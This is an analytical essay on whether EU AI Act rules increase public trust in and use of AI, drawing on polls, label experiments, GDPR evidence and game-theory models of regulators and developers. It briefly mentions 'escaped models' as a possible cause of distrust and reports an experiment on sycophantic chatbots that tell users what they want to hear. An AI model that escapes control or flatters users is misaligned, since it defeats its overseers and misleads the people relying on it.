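On 20 August 2026, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI itself. The French figures above show the reverse, but this is less surprising given how much they depended on the middle answer. On 2 December, Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reported a new poll, which covered six EU countries according to the Greek version, *Η πλειοψηφία των πολιτών σε 6 χώρες της ΕΕ δεν εμπιστεύεται* (2026). However, its headline finding is about personal data, and people can distrust Google with their emails and still rely on its chatbot.

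A nine-country survey published in September found less hostility. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 35 per cent of people in continental Europe thought AI was already harming society. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent were neutral or unsure about its merits. People generally wanted rules rather than bans.

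To show that the escaped models caused any distrust recorded in these polls, pollsters would have to ask comparable samples the same question before and after July.

### How the question shapes the answer

Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to questions about one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion. Willingness to trust was 52 per cent for healthcare, 45 for AI in general, 44 for generative AI and 42 for hiring and promotion. Because of the random assignment, the ten-point gap between the highest and lowest figures comes from the subject people were asked about rather than differences between the groups. Someone asked only about "AI" may be thinking of a cancer scan, a chatbot or losing a job to AI.

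The figure for generative AI is the most relevant to the AI Act's rules on models, but it fits them poorly. Whether people trust a chatbot's answers has little to do with whether its developer should assess the risk of cyberattacks.

The available answers also matter. In the Eurobarometer, the alternative to careful regulation was development without restrictions, which HTN reports only 15 per cent preferred. Someone who wanted to ban two dangerous uses and leave everything else alone would probably have chosen careful regulation, as would someone who wanted every model licensed.

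In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72 per cent of 3,513 UK residents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute. The polling organisation NatCen collected the answers in November 2024 from a randomly recruited panel. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that the survey focused on specific uses of AI because opinions vary between them. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports that nearly nine in ten respondents thought it important that the government or regulators could halt the use of AI.

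The 72 per cent was up from 62 per cent in the first survey, from November 2022 (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2023). Part of the rise may come from changes to the survey. The first covered Great Britain and the second the whole UK, and the list of AI uses also changed (Modhvadia, *How do people feel about AI?*).

In a later poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 89 per cent of the British public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. In the Melbourne study, the independent regulator was the least popular of the five options. The two studies covered different countries and used different wording, and "with enforcement powers" makes a regulator sound more useful.

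Most of these sponsors have an interest in the subject. The Commission proposed the AI Act and now enforces part of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants stronger regulation in Britain. KPMG advises companies, and the Melbourne study recommends that organisations invest in AI training and governance, which consultants sell. The Tony Blair Institute published *What the UK Thinks About AI* as part of its argument for building trust so that people adopt AI faster. Sponsors mostly influence which questions people are asked and which results make the headline. That doesn't make the figures false, but it does make the full questionnaire more useful than the press release.

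### Does confidence in the rules create trust?

The best survey evidence for the Commission's argument is a statistical model in the Melbourne study. Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once and accounts for errors in measuring attitudes. They linked four groups of beliefs to trust in AI, and trust to acceptance, or how far people approve of AI's use.

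The strength of each link is given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The link between institutions and trust is 0.62. So if one person's confidence in institutions is one standard deviation above another's, and the two are alike on the other factors in the model, the first person's trust should be 0.62 standard deviations higher on average. The link between trust and acceptance is 0.43. To get the total link between institutions and acceptance, multiply the two and add the direct link of 0.17:

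0.62 × 0.43 + 0.17 ≈ 0.44

| Belief | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws are adequate, and institutions will use AI well | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| AI brings benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| I understand AI and can use it | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| AI brings risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Confidence in institutions has by far the strongest link to trust (0.62). But this factor combines the belief that laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence in governments, technology companies, universities and hospitals, so the figure does not measure the effect of laws.

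The two linked measures also overlap. One of the four statements used to measure the adequacy of the rules was that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with AI. Anyone who is comfortable with AI, for whatever reason, is likely to agree with that statement.

A bigger difficulty is that the direction of cause is unclear. Laux and colleagues also considered it unsettled for trust in institutions and acceptance of risk. Pew's results would fit equally well if people who already like AI assume that it is under control. In Greece, 51 per cent of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16 per cent of those who were mainly concerned. Something else might also cause both trust in AI and confidence in the rules. In the Melbourne study, 69 per cent of people with high incomes thought the rules were adequate, compared with 28 per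 cent of those with low incomes, and people with high incomes were also about twice as likely to trust AI.

In an invented survey of 100 people, 40 think the rules for AI are adequate, and 28 of them (70 per cent) trust AI. The other 60 think the rules are inadequate, and 18 of them (30 per cent) trust AI. A new law then persuades 20 of those 60 that the rules are adequate. If belief in the rules creates trust, each of the 20 goes from a 30 per cent chance of trusting AI to a 70 per cent chance, and the total who trust AI rises by about eight from 46. If trust creates belief in the rules, or income creates both, the total stays at 46. The survey, taken before the law, would give the same results in each case.

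The researchers themselves warn that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from their data, although they call the four factors "drivers" of trust.

### Use grew while trust fell

Gillespie and colleagues had asked many of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI had dropped from 52 to 43 per cent, and the share worried about it had risen from 49 to 62 per cent. But the share of employees who used AI at work had grown from 54 to 67 per cent. Opinions on whether the rules were adequate hadn't changed overall, so the fall in trust is unlikely to be explained by people losing confidence in the rules.

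Five of the 17 countries are in the EU:

| Country | Willingness to rely on AI (1 to 7), 2022 | 2024 | Employees using AI at work, 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 4.1 | 4.0 | 53% | 69% |
| Finland | 3.4 | 3.4 | 56% | 57% |
| France | 3.9 | 3.5 | 40% | 57% |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.6 | 41% | 50% |
| Netherlands | 4.0 | 3.6 | 31% | 49% |

Each survey used a new sample, so the table shows general trends but not whether the same people came to trust AI less while using it more.

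Official statistics show similar growth in use. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2025. Among individuals, 32.7 per cent had used generative AI in the previous three months. HTN reports that in the Eurobarometer from early 2026, about 40 per cent used it every week. In October, The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported that 42 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used AI, but that survey also counted software that helps managers schedule and assess staff, and most users described their use as limited and experimental.

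At any one time, people who trust AI more tend to use it more (the correlation in the Melbourne study is 0.48). But a person doesn't need much trust to ask a chatbot for a recipe or a first draft. Low-stakes use, or use where people check the result, can spread quickly even as people become more aware of AI's mistakes. Trust may matter more when a patient has to accept a diagnosis, but ordinary usage figures don't measure that effect.

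### Would people who want rules use AI more?

People can want AI regulated without wanting to use it themselves. In the Melbourne study, 88 per cent of respondents wanted laws against the spread of AI-generated misinformation. Such laws protect people from what others do with AI.

Support for regulation is also strongest among people who use AI least. Among those aged 55 and over, fewer than half of whom used AI regularly, 79 per cent supported regulation, compared with 61 per cent of the youngest group. Finns were the most likely to want regulation (86 per cent) and the least willing to trust AI (25 per cent). This could mean that regulation would lead doubtful people to trust AI, or that they want regulation to keep AI away from them.

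Suppose that 70 people out of 100 want regulation. If 45 of those 70 already use AI and another 20 have no use for it, a law could lead at most five to become new users. It might still lead existing users to trust AI with more serious tasks, but it might also restrict some things they do now.

Asking people whether regulation would make them trust AI more doesn't establish that it would. In the Melbourne study, 84 per cent said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws or policies governed its responsible use. But 74 to 86 per cent said the same about each of the other safeguards listed, from staff training to a right to opt out. It is easy to agree that a safeguard would help, and people are often poor at predicting their own behaviour.

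Reasons for not using AI are a little more informative, because they concern a choice people have already made. In the 2026 Eurobarometer, the main concerns holding people back from using AI were privacy (39 per cent), accuracy (36 per cent) and ethical problems or misuse (32 per cent). Rules could plausibly help with all of these. For businesses, Eurostat found that the most common barrier was a lack of skills (70.3 per cent), followed by uncertainty about legal consequences and concerns about data protection.

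Distrust seems to keep few employees from using AI at work. In the Melbourne study, 27 per cent of employees never used AI in their jobs, and 12 per cent of these non-users, or about 3 per cent of all employees, gave distrust as a reason. The share of non-users who cited distrust was higher in some countries, including Sweden and the Netherlands, but no more than 20 per cent. The most common reason, given by 58 per cent of non-users, was that AI tools weren't helpful or necessary for their work.

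## Do rules make people trust or use AI more?

No published study appears to have measured whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have changed public trust in AI. The Commission has been able to enforce them for only four months. There is more evidence on the narrower question of how people respond when they learn that someone has checked or certified an AI product. Unlike in surveys, researchers can choose at random who gets this information, which lets them separate its effect from people's existing attitudes.

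### Labels on AI products

In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski (2023) studied a Swiss label for digital services that outside auditors have checked against 35 criteria. In interviews, 12 people said such a label could increase their trust, but only two understood "fair user interaction", one of its four categories, as the designers meant it. Some worried that a label without figures on accuracy could lead to "blind trust".

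Scharowski then surveyed 302 Swiss adults, who rated their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100 before and after learning that the systems had the label. Trust beforehand averaged 67 for low-stakes uses such as route planning and 49 for high-stakes ones such as medical diagnosis. Everyone saw the label, so there was no comparison group, and people may have raised their second rating only because the researchers seemed to expect it.

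de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label only to some participants. In their first two experiments, with 128 and 232 people, participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides who gets an interview. On a scale from 1 to 7, a simple label raised people's intention to use such systems by 1.1 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second. A label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI increased trust further.

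The third experiment had a better sample, 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone rated two fictional systems. One group saw a label on system A only, and the other saw no labels.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Group that saw a label on A | Group that saw no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in A's competence | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Trust in B's competence | 3.92 | 4.21 |
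| Intention to use A | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Intention to use B | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised the intention to use A by 0.64 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was about the same for music recommendations as for job applications. But the label lowered the intention to use B by 0.29 points. This loss offset nearly half of A's gain. Averaged over both systems, intention was 3.54 in the group that saw a label and 3.36 in the group that did not. A shift from B to A is welcome if A, the certified product, is better, but it does not increase overall use of AI.

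The experiment may also overstate the effect of a label in a shop or an app store. Participants read that each unlabelled AI system "has not received" a certificate, which companies don't usually mention when they sell a product without one.

The bigger difficulty is that a certificate sets one product apart from others, while the AI Act's model rules apply to every provider on the EU market. The notice "EU rules apply to this model" would be true of all the leading chatbots, so it would give people no reason to prefer one of them.

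Other experiments found weaker effects. The preregistered study *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't affect trust in AI systems, though trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. If that holds more widely, an EU seal might work better in Germany than in Greece, where far fewer people trust the EU to regulate AI. The type of institution may matter too, since people seem to approve more of non-profit certifiers than of commercial ones (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024, *A consumer perspective of AI certification*).

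One explanation for the mixed results, mentioned in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), is that labels work best on systems that seem moderately trustworthy and do less for those people already consider very good or very bad.

A label can also be designed to lower trust where that is appropriate. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria made-up smart fridges and voice assistants, with a green, yellow or red light assigned at random. Trust, intention to use and the price people said they would pay all rose with the level shown. People rated products without a label much like those with a yellow light. A label like this comes closer to O'Neill's aim of placing trust well than a seal that can only reassure. But someone would have to decide which models deserve a red light, and the participants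 didn't know how the levels were set.

General information about the rules or principles behind AI seems to affect trust less than a certificate for a particular product. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues. General information about ethical AI had little effect on whether citizens trusted or supported government AI projects. Citizens' existing views on privacy, government and AI were better predictors. The AI Act is closer to this kind of information than to a product certificate, because most people who hear of the Act will hear of it in general terms.

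Calling AI "trustworthy" seems to do little to make people accept it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, found no significant difference between the two labels in people's acceptance of AI in cars, although "trustworthy" made them more likely to think that the AI cared about their wellbeing. Ryan's proposal to say "reliable AI" instead would therefore probably not reduce acceptance.

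### Opinions and behaviour

None of the positive results above show that people used a product more, because the participants only rated imaginary systems and said what they would do. Someone may trust a chatbot less after reading a warning but still take its advice.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on labels for "sycophantic" AI, which tells users what they want to hear. Some participants saw no label, some a notice that they were dealing with AI, and others a warning about sycophancy, with or without a description of its effects. The two warnings lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. People also said they were slightly less likely to return to the system, but the warnings had limited effect on how susceptible they were to its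 advice.

These were warnings, so the result may not apply to reassuring labels. It still suggests that small changes in trust measured by surveys predict behaviour poorly.

The plain notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect in this experiment. The AI Act requires a similar notice for chatbots, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that it could increase trust, whereas lawmakers hoped it would make people more careful. The paper cites an early Meta-funded test of the Act's labels, in which users were more likely to trust an application when they knew it was AI. Neither result supports the idea that telling people they are talking to a machine makes them cautious.

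People's trust in a system may depend more on what they see it do than on any label attached to it. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) reports an experiment in which signs that people had labelled the training data well increased trust, but not when the system gave biased results. A regulator that wants lasting trust would do better to prevent biased results than to advertise the quality of the training data.

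### Did the data protection law raise trust?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a natural test of the Commission's argument. It took effect across the EU in May 2018, and lawmakers expected it to build trust in the digital economy.

Bauer and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the GDPR had increased trust in Germany. They surveyed the same people around the date the law took effect and ran an experiment in which some people received information about it. According to LMU Munich's description of the wider project, the researchers tracked awareness of the GDPR over time and tested whether information about it changed trust in organisations that collect data. Neither the survey nor the experiment supported the hypothesis.

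Two datasets show how researchers can study such questions. Keusch (2019) archived a German online survey with three rounds, which lets researchers follow changes in the same people's answers. In *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing*, another German survey, people rated how much they trusted Google and Facebook to protect personal data before and after reading excerpts from either the GDPR or the rules on air passengers' rights. Because both groups read about an EU law that protects consumers, a difference between them would have to come from the content of the GDPR, not from a warmer feeling towards EU law in general.

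Other evidence on the GDPR is weaker. In *GDPR was supposed to boost consumer trust. Has it succeeded?*, Castro and Chivot (2019) pointed out that Europeans' trust in the internet was at its lowest in a decade a year after the law took effect. They concluded that the GDPR had not affected trust and that policymakers should stop assuming more regulation creates it. But trust might have fallen further without the law, since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data broke only two months before it took effect.

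The claim that rules increase trust is no better supported. Help Net Security's *How many adults trust companies with their personal data?* reports a survey by TrustArc, a company that sells privacy services, in which 36 per cent of adults said they trusted companies more with their data since the GDPR. But those adults may not remember how much they trusted companies before the law.

If people have to notice a law before it can affect their trust, the GDPR had a much better chance than the AI Act's model rules. It led websites to ask for consent and gave people rights they could use, and 47 per cent of TrustArc's respondents said they had used some of them. Only the company and the AI Office see a full Model Report. If the GDPR didn't measurably raise trust despite being so visible, the model rules are unlikely to do so through awareness alone.

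A survey taken around the date a law takes effect can't detect the accidents and scandals that the law will prevent over the next ten years. The GDPR's visibility may also have reduced trust, since consent requests remind people that someone wants their data, a problem the AI Act's model rules don't have.

### A game with users, developers and regulators

Experiments with labels test whether participants believe a certificate, and take for granted that a regulator did the work behind it. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) use game theory to ask why a regulator would do that work.

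The model has many users, developers and regulators, who meet in groups of three, one of each. The user either trusts and adopts an AI system or refuses it. The developer either builds a safe system, which costs more, or an unsafe one. The regulator either pays to enforce the rules or doesn't enforce them. People copy others in the same role who are doing better, so profitable choices spread.

The table uses the paper's numbers, except for the harm from unsafe AI, which is invented. The user gains 4 from adopting a safe system and loses 2 from adopting an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 from a sale. Making the system safe costs it 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe one is 1.5. The regulator gets funding of 4 when the user adopts, and spends 0.5 on enforcement plus another 0.5 to punish a violation.

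| If the user adopts | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe system, rules enforced | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe system, rules not enforced | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe system, rules enforced | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe system, rules not enforced | −2 | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, the user gets nothing, and a developer or regulator that has paid for safety or enforcement loses 0.5.

Start with the developer. With an enforcing regulator, a safe system earns 3.5 and an unsafe one 2.5, so safety pays. Without enforcement, the unsafe system earns more. If x is the share of users who trust and z is the share of regulators who enforce, the developer's average gain from choosing safety is:

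1.5 × x × z − 0.5

If everyone trusts AI, this is positive only when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but no penalty works if no regulators enforce the rules.

z falls to zero because enforcing the rules leaves the regulator worse off, whatever the others do. The regulator receives its funding when people adopt AI, even if it has done nothing to make the AI safe. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules, developers stop paying for safety, and users eventually refuse the product. More trust at the start wouldn't prevent this, because it would bring the same funding to regulators whether or not they enforce the rules.

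Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators for catching violations. In the second, users can see a regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules, so a regulator that doesn't enforce them loses its funding. The next table shows how much a regulator gains or loses by enforcing the rules when all users are willing to adopt AI. The reward is 2 per violation caught, and the last two columns include no reward.

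| Share of developers that are safe | No remedy | Reward for catching violations | Users can judge regulators | Same, but enforcement costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.9 | 0.7 | 3.1 | −1.4 |
| 80% | −0.6 | −0.2 | 3.4 | −1.1 |
| 100% | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |

In the model, rewarding regulators for catching violations works while there are many to catch. Once most developers are safe, a regulator earns too little from catching the rest and stops looking, which makes unsafe development profitable again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. If users can judge regulators, enforcement remains worthwhile even when every developer is safe, because users would leave a regulator that stopped enforcing. But regulators lose this incentive if enforcement costs more than the funding it brings in.

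The results also depend on how bad unsafe AI is. If an unsafe system is still worth 1 to its user instead of −2, then without information about regulators, everyone adopts AI whether or not it is safe, and developers have no reason to improve it. High uptake in this model can therefore mean that users accept poor products.

The model fits the EU only loosely, because the Commission doesn't compete with other regulators for the public's trust and its budget doesn't rise when more people use chatbots. Private evaluators are a better match, since they compete for developers' business. If customers could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, developers would have a reason to hire the careful ones. The public would struggle to tell them apart now, because companies disclose little about who tested what. Alalawi and colleagues want people to be able to see which evaluation belongs to which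 model, and suggest that evaluators register their tests in advance.

### What if users check for themselves?

In that model, trusting AI and using it are the same thing, but people can use a chatbot every day and still check everything it writes. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines trust as checking less often. For example, a user might check a system until it has been safe three times in a row, then check it only a quarter of the time.

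The game has no separate regulator, only a penalty for unsafe systems. In one example, a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its system, safety costs 0.5, the penalty is 0.1, and a user can return for up to ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round, while an unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks. A user who always checks leaves after the first round, so the unsafe developer earns 3.9 only once, an average of 0.39 over the ten rounds.

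Cutting corners therefore pays only if enough people trust blindly. If b is their share and everyone else checks, the developer prefers an unsafe system when:

3.9 × b + 0.39 × (1 − b) > 3.5

That happens when b is above about 89 per cent. A few careful users can protect everyone else, even with a weak penalty. With a penalty of 1, an unsafe developer earns at most 3 a round, so developing safely earns more even if nobody checks.

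But checking takes time and effort. In the simulations with the weak penalty, developers made safe systems when checking was easy. When the burden of a check was set at 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, as users relaxed and developers took advantage. When it was set at 1, most users eventually gave up on AI and developers kept making unsafe systems. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI needs penalties larger than the cost of safety, and checks that are easy enough for users to do at least occasionally.

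For models with systemic risk, ordinary users can't do much of this checking. They can notice a wrong date in an answer, but they can't tell whether thieves could steal the model's weights or whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. At best, the public could check on the people who assess these risks.

Both papers show what follows from their assumptions. They don't estimate how many real users check, or how much a fine changes a developer's behaviour. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses language models as the users, developers and regulators in a similar game. It therefore doesn't have to assume that players simply copy one another, but the players still aren't members of the public.

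### Do rules make firms adopt more AI or less?

A firm cares about being sued or having to abandon an AI tool it has paid for, though it may not care whether it trusts AI. The Commission expected clear rules to reduce these risks. Critics expect compliance costs to outweigh the benefit.

A clear rule can make some firms more likely to use AI and others less likely. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that unclear law will force it to scrap a tool, at a loss of €200,000. That is an expected loss of €20,000. A clear rule that removes the risk makes the tool more attractive if it costs €10,000 to follow, but less attractive if it costs €30,000. A small firm with less at stake may therefore lose from a rule that helps a large one.

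In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) showed more than a thousand American managers different, randomly chosen proposals for AI regulation, then asked about ethical issues and their plans to adopt AI. Information about regulation made the managers more aware of ethical issues. That could raise or lower adoption, since a manager who takes privacy more seriously might look for a better product or decide to wait. The managers were also responding to proposals in a survey rather than to a law they had to follow.

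European statistics don't show whether the Act made businesses more or less likely to use AI. The share of EU businesses using AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the Act was being finalized and starting to apply. This makes it hard to argue that the law stopped adoption, but cheaper and better AI could have produced as much growth, or more, without the Act. Eurostat's finding that firms worry about legal consequences doesn't help much either, because firms can worry when rules are unclear or when they are clear and strict.

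The delay to the high-risk rules allows a better test. From December 2027, recruitment tools will have to meet requirements that many other office tools won't. Researchers could measure how fast firms are adopting both kinds now and see whether the gap changes when the rules apply. They would have to allow for firms that prepare early, and count firms that switch to a compliant tool separately from those that stop using AI.

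The model rules would affect most firms indirectly. A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model gets documentation from the model's developer, which could save it work. It may also pay more if the developer passes on its costs, or wait longer for a new model. Researchers could usefully ask such companies what documentation they received, whether it changed their choice of model, and what they would have done without it.

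### A study that could measure the effect on trust

An experiment could give three groups true information about EU law. The first would read that the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess the models' risks, and that the Commission can fine the developers. The second would read about an unrelated EU law, such as the one on passengers' rights. The third would read about the developers' duties and also learn that the Commission had examined a particular model and made its developer fix a problem. This last part of the experiment would have to wait, because the Commission hasn't yet announced such a case.

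The participants would then use chatbots instead of just rating them. Researchers could give them a task with real money at stake, let them choose between two models, and plant errors in some of the answers. The researchers would record which model people chose, how often they checked the answers, and how many of the errors they accepted. If the information made people use both models more but accept more errors, it would have increased use by making people careless.

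The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect of the sycophancy warnings on trust in the system's performance, the number of people in each group would have to be roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

With three groups, that is about 4,700 people. An experiment with only 128 participants would probably miss an effect this small.

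This would show the effect of telling people about the rules, but not the effect of the rules themselves when most people have never heard of them. To estimate that, researchers could survey the same people in the EU and the UK every few months and compare the changes in trust. If trust rose by three points in the EU and two in the UK, the one-point difference would be a first estimate of the Act's effect. It would probably be too low, because a developer that makes a model safer for Europe may sell the same model in Britain. The regular surveys would also need to start before the Commission's first fine, because researchers can't measure earlier trust afterwards.
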